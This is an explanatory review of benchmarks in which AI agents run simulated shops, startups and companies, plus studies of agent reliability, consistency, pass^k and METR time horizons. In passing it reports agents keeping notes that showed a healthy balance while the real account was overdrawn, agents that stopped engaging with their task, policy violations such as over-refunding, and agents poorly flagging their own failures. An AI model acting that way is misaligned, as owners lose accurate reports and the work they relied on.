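Qwen3.7-Max averaged ¥165,000, more than three times as much as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its worst run was below all five of Qwen3.6-Plus's runs. Its own five one-year runs ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790. In the worst, the agent lost 94 per cent of its starting money without going bankrupt, so the bankruptcy count doesn't include that run.

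This shows that a better average does not guarantee a better worst run, but it is weak evidence that Qwen3.7-Max is the riskier model. If the two models were equally good, the worst of their ten runs would come from Qwen3.7-Max half the time. The newer model was steadier by another measure, since its assets fell by an average of 43 per cent from their peak, compared with 58 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

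Most of the researchers behind the benchmark work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and Fan and colleagues note that it was one of the demonstrations at the launch of Qwen3.8-Max. The team so had an interest in the result, and could have improved its newer models for this kind of task. But it also reported that Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt four times and finished last, and it released the code so that others can check the results.

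### How the money ran out

GPT-5.5's two bankruptcies came from the delay between paying for stock and receiving money from its sale. The agent pays for stock immediately, but the platform holds the revenue from a sale until nine days after the agent ships the goods. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a batch of 40 accessories costs ¥2,447 and brings in its first cash on day 16. No run in the experiment had revenue to withdraw before day 15.

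On 3 January, the simulator warned one of the two agents that its balance no longer covered one day's operating costs of ¥460. By about day 8 both accounts were below zero, and on day 17 both shops were bankrupt. Neither had sold anything, whereas all 88 other runs had some sales. The instructions described the delay before revenue arrived only as "a few days", so an agent that spent nearly all its money in the first days was taking a large risk.

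In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus took more than four months to go bankrupt. The agent opened four shops on the first day and soon spent about three fifths of its money on stock. By 22 January it had 1,028 items in the warehouse and ¥29,070 in the bank. It kept buying faster than it sold, and by April the warehouse held 1,637 items. Storage costs more the longer an item stays unsold, so the daily storage bill rose from ¥74 in January to ¥426 in May. Half of the agent's 24 orders went to fraudulent suppliers at inflated prices.

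On 1 May the agent had ¥15 left. The account went below zero the next morning, and the agent closed three of the four shops only one day before the limit, too late to raise enough money. There was no sudden shock in this run, and the agent had more than three months to stop buying or cut its prices. It never used the simulator's note storage in any of its five runs.

In a third type of bankruptcy, costs grow with the business. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 12 models a simulated startup with $200,000 and eight employees to run for one year, with three seeds per model. The agent earns money by completing contracts, and each completed contract raises the pay of the employees who worked on it. About a third of clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the work at least triples, so the agent almost always misses the deadline and pays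 a penalty of 35 per cent of the promised reward. The agent can identify these clients only from its past failures, and it has to keep notes on them because the harness removes messages after 20 turns.

Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash had no bankruptcies, and Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had one each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each went bankrupt in two of their three runs.

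He and colleagues attribute 47 per cent of bankruptcies to dishonest clients the agent failed to detect. That can't be a share of these 14 runs, because six runs would be 43 per cent and seven would be 50 per cent. It may be a share of missed deadlines, which the paper also breaks down by cause. Either way, dishonest clients were the most common problem, and two thirds of runs had no note about clients to avoid.

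An agent can also go bankrupt by doing almost nothing. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as the finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months, starting with $15 million. Each month the agent can close the books to get an accurate view of the company's finances, try to raise money, or pass. Money takes up to six months to arrive, so the agent has to request it well in advance.

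GPT-5.4 took no action in 99.1 per cent of months and went bankrupt in all five runs, after 43 months on average. It examined the company at the start, kept relying on that analysis as it went out of date, and then stopped engaging with the task. Qwen3.5-397B was much more active but survived only one run in five. It made forecasts repeatedly, never closed the books, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

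### Confusion or risk

A bankruptcy count includes both agents that lost track of their business and agents that understood it but took too large a risk. These failures need different remedies. A spending limit might have saved GPT-5.5's shops, but it wouldn't help an agent that has lost track of its business.

The traces from He and colleagues include a fairly clear coherence failure. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct formula for whether it could finish a contract by its deadline, and made a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four without checking any of them. It later stopped updating its notes, which still listed a balance of $152,000 when the real balance was $3,000 below zero.

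Grok 4.20 failed even though its notes correctly recorded that the company had one month of money left and named a client to avoid. With six days of money left, it accepted a contract from another client, for whom it had never completed a job. It also left one contract neither finished nor cancelled for 81 days. This doesn't fit the definition of a coherence failure well, because the agent had no false belief to correct and wasn't in a loop, but it wasn't a calculated risk either.

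Repetitive behaviour doesn't always lead to bankruptcy. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same four commands every turn, rarely inspected a contract and accepted 12 contracts from dishonest clients, all of which failed. It survived all three runs and nearly doubled its money on average, because it completed enough work for honest clients to cover the losses. The same habits might have bankrupted it in a simulator with more dishonest clients.

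In the online shops, models that took more risk often earned more. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 earned the most and kept the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. The three models that always had more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. An agent trying to maximize its expected score may therefore reasonably accept some chance of bankruptcy, particularly because the simulator caps the loss.

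Some overdrafts were oversights. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn mornings in E-Commerce Bench runs, the agent already had enough money in its platform account to cover the shortfall. Withdrawing it is free and takes ten simulated minutes. The simulator doesn't display how many overdrawn mornings have passed in a row, so an agent has to count them itself.

*MerchantBench* describes similar problems in 48 runs, each a year long, with eight models and two harnesses. Agents gradually stopped acting, paid attention to fewer parts of the business, or reinforced wrong assumptions by saving them in memory. The best combination of model and harness reached 27.3 per cent of human participants' final net assets.

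### Better best runs with the same number of failures

The results in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) are much less encouraging than those from the online shops. Each agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large customers, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations. The run ends when cash falls below zero. Every model had three runs, all with the same seed, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

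| Bankrupt runs out of three | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | Qwen3.7-Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 3 | GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each went bankrupt in two of three runs, but GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,260 and GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million. This is almost exactly what we would expect if only the good runs had improved. Judging by the survival times, GPT-5.6 Sol also went bankrupt sooner, on about days 187 and 195, compared with about days 267 and 436 for GPT-5.5.

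The Claude models follow the same pattern. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each had one bankruptcy, while their best results rose from $70,620 for Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million for Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Fable 5. But each model had only three runs, and one bankruptcy in three runs is consistent with almost any rate between 1 and 90 per cent, so the equal counts don't show that the models go bankrupt equally often.

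Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol second even though two of its three runs went bankrupt. An owner couldn't choose the best run afterward. If the bankrupt runs count as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average is about $3.8 million, still a large profit on the initial $1 million.

The three models that survived every run each lost more than 60 per cent of their starting money, even in their best run. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished its best run with $75,126, having lost most of its money. It still did better than Gemini 3 Flash, which was bankrupt by day 150 in all three runs.

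The definition of a collapse is hard to apply to some profitable runs. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customers go and had none left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 reached zero customers around the middle of its best run. Having no customers would look like failure in a real company, but only the cash on the last day counts in this simulator, so winding down the company can be a sensible plan.

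A company can survive and make a large profit in this simulator. A simple program without a language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the agents. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues chose the program's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, while each agent had to learn how the market worked during its run.

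### Twenty-four results from three seeds

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has the most results per model and the newest models. It simulates eight companies, each run by a different language model, that compete for the same customers for 500 days. Each company starts with $500,000.

| Agent | Bankrupt runs | Average profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 24 | $117,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 24 | $98,000 |
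| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0 of 24 | $8,000 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 0 of 24 | −$47,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | −$115,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 24 | −$120,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | −$159,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | −$314,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | −$435,000 |

Each model's 24 results come from only three seeds, which set the demand and shocks that all companies face. For each seed, Yan and colleagues ran the market once with all eight models and then eight more times, each time replacing one model with the program that follows fixed rules. Each model therefore appears in eight markets per seed, with the same starting position and almost the same rivals every time. A record without a bankruptcy would put a model's collapse rate below 12 per cent if its 24 results came from separate worlds, but these markets are too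 similar to support that limit.

If GPT-6 Astra survives one market because the seed is easy, it will probably survive the other seven markets with that seed. If results from the same seed had a correlation of 0.25, the 24 results would contain about as much information as 9 independent ones, and the upper limit on its bankruptcy rate would be 29 per cent. With a perfect correlation, they would contain only as much as three, and the limit would be 63 per cent. The correlation can't be perfect for every model, because Doubao went bankrupt nine times, and a perfect correlation would make bankruptcies come in multiples of eight.

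The models also affect each other's results, so a bankruptcy rate from this simulator may not hold against different competitors. Doubao tended to copy DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes undercut them, so its bankruptcies may depend partly on having that rival. Claude Sonnet 5 did $196,000 worse on average with GPT-5.6 Sol in the market than when the fixed rules replaced GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even if all the results were independent, the difference between zero bankruptcies for GPT-6 Astra and three for Claude Sonnet 5 would not be statistically significant (p = 0.23). The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Doubao would be significant (p = 0.002), but they come from different developers, so it is weak evidence of progress from one generation to the next.

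CEO Arena also gives some protection to agents that stop making decisions. Agents set their company's policy once a week, and if an agent doesn't submit a decision, the previous policy continues. The company keeps ordering stock and selling products, at least until conditions change. In Vending-Bench, an agent that stopped using its tools also stopped restocking the machine. This difference could make bankruptcies rarer in CEO Arena even if the models are no more coherent.

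Yan and colleagues work mainly at DeepWisdom and several universities rather than at Alibaba, so Qwen 3.8 Max's record in their simulator gives some outside support to the Qwen team's finding that its newest model rarely goes bankrupt.

### Harder tasks rather than older models

A model can look reliable in one simulator and fragile in another. The table shows bankruptcies for eleven models that ran both the online shops and the software company. GLM 5.2 has ten runs in the shops because Fan and colleagues tested it at two reasoning settings. The DeepSeek model in the shops was a preview version.

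| Model | Online shops | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
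| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 2 of 60 | 15 of 33 |

These models went bankrupt in 3 per cent of runs in the shops and 45 per cent in the software company. That difference is larger than most of the differences between a model and its successor. Comparing an old model's result in the software company with a new model's result in the shops would therefore show a large improvement even if the models were identical.

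The rules explain part of the difference. The software company fails on the first day its cash is below zero, while a shop has ten days to recover. The software company also starts with no customers and faces competitors that respond to its improvements. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better.

In another version that lasted only 50 days, no model finished with more money than it started with. This suggests that the agents were making poor business decisions from the beginning rather than losing coherence after hundreds of days. The result isn't conclusive, because a new company may need more than 50 days to recover what it spends on finding customers.

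The harness also affects results. Chen and colleagues mostly used a simple one that clears the agent's history every simulated week, keeping only a file of notes. When they instead ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding tools made by the models' developers, both models took fewer turns per day and did worse.

Only about one in six agent runs in the simulated lender survived all 132 months. Most failures occurred between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned from good to bad, which suggests that the downturn caused them. The two human finance professionals who took part had built up large reserves by then and survived, but most agents had not built up such reserves. A three-year test would have missed most of the bankruptcies.

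The same model can do well in one simulation and go bankrupt in another. GPT-5.4 went bankrupt in all five runs as the lender's finance chief, but in none of its three runs with the startup, where it was among the three most profitable models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average in the startup test and no bankruptcies there, but it went bankrupt in two of five years in the online shops.

Small samples can also create differences that look like effects of model size. Han and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, survived 80 per cent of its runs, while the far larger Qwen3.5-397B survived only 20 per cent. With five runs each, that is four survivals against one, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival rate of 50 per cent can't come from five runs, and the spread of its results is consistent with two runs, one of which survived.

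### Older and newer models of the same family

The table includes every pair of successive models from the same product line that were tested in the same simulator, whether or not the newer model improved. It leaves out steps between lines, such as Gemini Pro to Gemini Flash or Qwen Plus to Qwen Max, except for GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Neither model in that pair had any bankruptcies, so including it doesn't affect the comparison. The startup and lender tests contributed no pairs.

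| Simulator | Older model | Bankrupt | Newer model | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 5 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 5 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Qwen3.5-Plus | 4 of 5 | Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 of 5 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Qwen3.7-Max | 0 of 5 | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0 of 5 |
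| E-Commerce Bench | GLM 5.1 | 0 of 5 | GLM 5.2 | 0 of 10 |
| E-Commerce Bench | Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 5 | Kimi K3 | 0 of 5 |
| CEO-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 |
| CEO-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 |
| CEO-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 3 |
| CEO-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 of 3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 |
| CEO-Bench | GLM 5.1 | 3 of 3 | GLM 5.2 | 2 of 3 |
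| CEO Arena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 24 | GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 24 |

The newer model went bankrupt less often in five pairs, equally often in eight, and more often in none. Older models had 18 of the 24 bankruptcies. If the two models in each pair were equally likely to go bankrupt, the newer ones would have six or fewer of the bankruptcies about 0.1 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that newer models go bankrupt less often in at least some of these simulated worlds.

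Most of that evidence comes from the online shops, where older models had all eight bankruptcies. In the software company, older models had ten and newer models had six, a split that would happen by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Without the two Gemini models, the split is seven to six. Each simulator used only one seed.

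## Repeated trials of shorter tasks

A simulated year can cost hundreds of dollars, so most business simulators have only a handful of runs per model. Tasks that take an agent minutes are much cheaper, so researchers can give each model a hundred of them and repeat each one several times. These tests are too short to show a collapse that takes months to develop, but they can measure how often a model fails at a task it has completed before.

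### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The paper used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task several times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail at random.

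They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same. Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions are reworded. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, for example by refunding too much, and how serious the violations are.

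The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent would still score well.

One part of the consistency score, outcome consistency, measures only success and failure. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the task's score is:

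outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes in five attempts score 1. Four in five score (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, three in five score 0.04, and an even split scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

An earlier version of the formula understated agents' consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, it scored every task zero if its runs disagreed at all, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Figures from the first preprint are therefore not comparable with the corrected ones.

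The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and hardly present on GAIA. The table compares four Google models using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for the company. The 2.5 models came out in 2025 and the other two in 2026.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
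|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
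| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Consistency rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 from one generation to the next. On GAIA, the newest models from the other two developers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

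How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, even the least accurate of the 15 agents, which succeeded 17 per cent of the time, had a reliability score of 0.69, and the highest reliability score was 0.87, so accuracy had far more room to rise. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removed. By that measure, reliability lagged from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro on GAIA, where the error rate halved but the reliability shortfall fell only from 0.22 to 0.18. It kept up between the two Flash models on τ-bench, where the error rate and the reliability shortfall both roughly halved.

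In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability is not necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

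### Consistent failure

An agent that fails every attempt has a p of 0, so its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. This affects the results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, where an agent with an accuracy of 12.9 per cent has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies between 68 and 80 per cent.

Low accuracy guarantees a fairly high consistency score. An agent with an average success rate of a can't score below (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 for the agent at 12.9 per cent, while an agent that succeeds half the time could score 0. A newer model that succeeds half the time may therefore look less consistent than a predecessor that nearly always failed.

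If the formula were applied to a simulated business, a model that collapsed in 80 per cent of its runs would score 0.36, the same as one that collapsed in 20 per cent. If a new version cut the collapse rate from 100 to 50 per cent, the score would drop from 1 to 0.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this property because they wanted a measure that doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, since its owner can give those tasks to someone else. That is reasonable for a customer-service agent with many separate jobs, but of little help to someone who wants an agent to run one shop for a year.

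An agent can also be inconsistent without breaking down catastrophically. If it fails a τ-bench task, it may have refunded the wrong amount, and it then starts the next task with a clean history. The safety score is more relevant to catastrophic runs because it accounts for severity, and it has improved. The share of τ-bench runs with a rule violation fell from 14 to 3 per cent between the two Flash models and from 12 to 6 per cent between the two Pro models. Those percentages cover just 26 tasks, and a language model, GPT-4o, judged what counted as a violation.

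### Succeeding every time

Consistent failure raises outcome consistency but not pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged here over tasks. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 90 per cent. Other agents with that average can have a pass^8 anywhere between these two figures.

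Researchers estimate pass^k from n runs of a task by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 for that task is 47 per cent.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured pass^k on OSWorld, a set of computer desktop tasks for agents. With GPT-5, their agent solved about 78 per cent of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 per cent all ten times. It therefore solved about four in ten tasks in some attempts but not others. The table gives results for three runs per task.

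| Model | Average success | Pass^3 | Pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

Pass^3 is far above the last column because failures cluster in certain tasks. Multiplying an average success rate by itself therefore makes an agent look much less reliable than it is. The three models come from different developers, and GPT-5 used a different harness from the others, so the table can't show progress between generations.

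Some of the inconsistency comes from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, pass^3 rose to 57.6 per cent for GPT-5 and 67.3 per cent for Claude. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude's pass^3 to 55.7 per cent. The researchers also removed the randomness from three smaller models' word choice. Two became more reliable and one became less so, but all three still failed some tasks that they had solved in another attempt.

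The τ-bench scores are detailed enough to work out pass^3 for successive Gemini models. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but these scores fit three, because every accuracy is a whole number of successes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task with mixed results has an outcome consistency of 1/9 and any other task scores 1, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the average. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average of 0.86 means four mixed tasks. The model had 63 successes in total, so it must have solved 19 tasks in all three runs. For some models, the scores fit more than one value of pass^3. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

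| Model | Successful runs out of 78 | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time, out of 26 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 8 | 10 to 12 | 38–46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 | 19 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 10 | 12 to 15 | 46–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 6 | 18 or 19 | 69–73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 5 | 18 or 19 | 69–73% |

Between the Flash models, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points and pass^3 by at least 27. Between the Pro models, accuracy rose by 10 points and pass^3 by at least 11. Measured by pass^3, reliability improved at least as fast as accuracy, but the overall reliability scores for the same runs suggest much slower progress.

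Part of the reason is arithmetic. If all tasks were equally hard, raising the success rate from 80 to 90 per cent would raise pass^3 from 51 to 73 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues designed their score to exclude this effect so that they could measure consistency separately from capability. Pass^k is more useful to an owner who needs a job done correctly every time, because that owner benefits from either kind of improvement. With only 26 tasks, the gain between the Pro models could still be due to chance.

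### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR's time horizons allow a similar comparison over longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two horizons for each model, the task lengths in human working time at which the model should succeed 50 and 80 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent horizon doesn't measure consistency as pass^k does. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating success to the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. An 80 per cent horizon of one hour could mean that a model succeeds four times in five on every one-hour task, or that it always succeeds on 80 per cent of them and never on the rest.

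tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures for two OpenAI models. The horizons of o3 were 92 minutes at 50 per cent and 20 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 4.6. For GPT-5 they were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. The 50 per cent horizon grew by about half and the 80 per cent horizon by a quarter, so the gap widened a little in this step. Both ratios lie within the range of four to six that METR had already reported for earlier models.

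Horizons for later models are much longer and much less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave 50 per cent horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the model. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether the 80 per cent horizon grew as quickly. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

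If the 50 and 80 per cent horizons both grow and the ratio between them stays constant, reliability on a task of fixed length still improves. In METR's model, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A constant ratio of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.86. With that β, the failure rate on a one-hour task would be 36 per cent for a model with a two-hour 50 per cent horizon, 20 per cent with a five-hour horizon and 11 per cent with a twelve-hour horizon.

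But each of these models would still fail half the time at its own 50 per cent horizon, and people tend to give more capable agents longer tasks. Someone who always assigns the longest job an agent can plausibly do would see no gain in reliability. A simulated year stays the same length as models change, so failures on it could keep falling even if the ratio stayed constant.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to consistency. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The 80 per cent horizons of o3 and GPT-5 fall in this range, so a small gain in ability can lengthen them a great deal. Once both of a model's horizons exceed 30 minutes, the ratio between them may shrink even if the model is no more consistent.

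Errors in the human times matter less for the ratio than for the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the error affected all tasks equally, it would move both horizons by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The apparent conflict with Rabanser and colleagues comes from different definitions of reliability. METR calls a model more reliable if it fails less often on tasks of a given length, while Rabanser and colleagues try to remove that effect from their score.

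### Drift during a run

Researchers can also use repeated runs to compare a model's successes with its own failures on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use office, coding and data software. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Of the model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5 per cent succeeded every time, 65 per cent failed every time and 22.5 per cent had mixed results. Of the pairs with at least one success, 64 per cent also had a failure.

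For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. Each run's score was the number of tools it shared with this set, divided by the total number of different tools in the two sets combined. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. This difference was close to zero halfway through the runs and became clear only near the end. A call to an unusual tool raised the chance of another on the next step by about 23 percentage points.

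Lee interprets this as gradual drift that causes failure. The pattern resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. It also fits the evidence from long research tasks, where an agent's uncertainty at the halfway point is a poor predictor of failure.

The causal claim is less certain. An agent that has made a mistake may try unusual tools to repair it, in which case the mistake caused the drift. Wang and colleagues found that the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through a failed run, long before Lee's measure shows a difference. The measure may miss early drift because a run that has just begun has used few tools. The association is also modest, since the successful runs were closer to the usual tools in only 60 per cent of the mixed cases.

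Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. This assumes that a restarted run would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. But a restarted run is just another attempt, and the average success rate in the mixed cases was 49 per cent, so a gain about half as large seems more realistic. The estimate also leaves out tasks on which the model always fails, where restarting would not help.

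### From minutes to a year

Success rates on short tasks can't be converted into a yearly collapse rate, because an agent running a business can recover from many of its mistakes, and short tests measure that recovery poorly. A Toolathlon task takes about 20 turns, while a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages. The agent that needed hundreds of useless messages to conclude that its goods had only been late would have failed any short test. In Lee's data, the link between drift and failure was weaker on longer tasks, perhaps because they gave the agent more chances to get back on course. Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over sessions of hours or days as a problem for future research.

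High robustness scores don't carry over well to long runs either. Most recent models handle broken tools almost perfectly, usually by trying again or finding another source. In the vending machine collapses of 2025, the tools worked, but the agent had a false belief about the delivery. Retrying can help with a temporary fault, but to correct a false belief, an agent has to question its own explanation.

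Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a standard of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision. If an agent had that chance of avoiding a final collapse each day, and the risk stayed constant, its chance of going a year without one would be 69 per cent at the lower figure and 99.6 per cent at the higher.

The findings about variation are more relevant to a long run. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever a model allowed it, and results still differed between attempts, so one good simulated year doesn't guarantee another under the same settings. Cosmetic changes affected results on OSWorld, which is a reason to test business agents in simulated worlds that differ only in details that shouldn't matter.

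Agents are also still poor at recognising their own failures, which matters most when nobody is supervising them. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it had completed correctly than about one it had failed. Guessing would score 0.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.57, down from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An owner who relied on such an agent to report that its business was in trouble would often not be warned.

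## Bad runs that the final balance does not show

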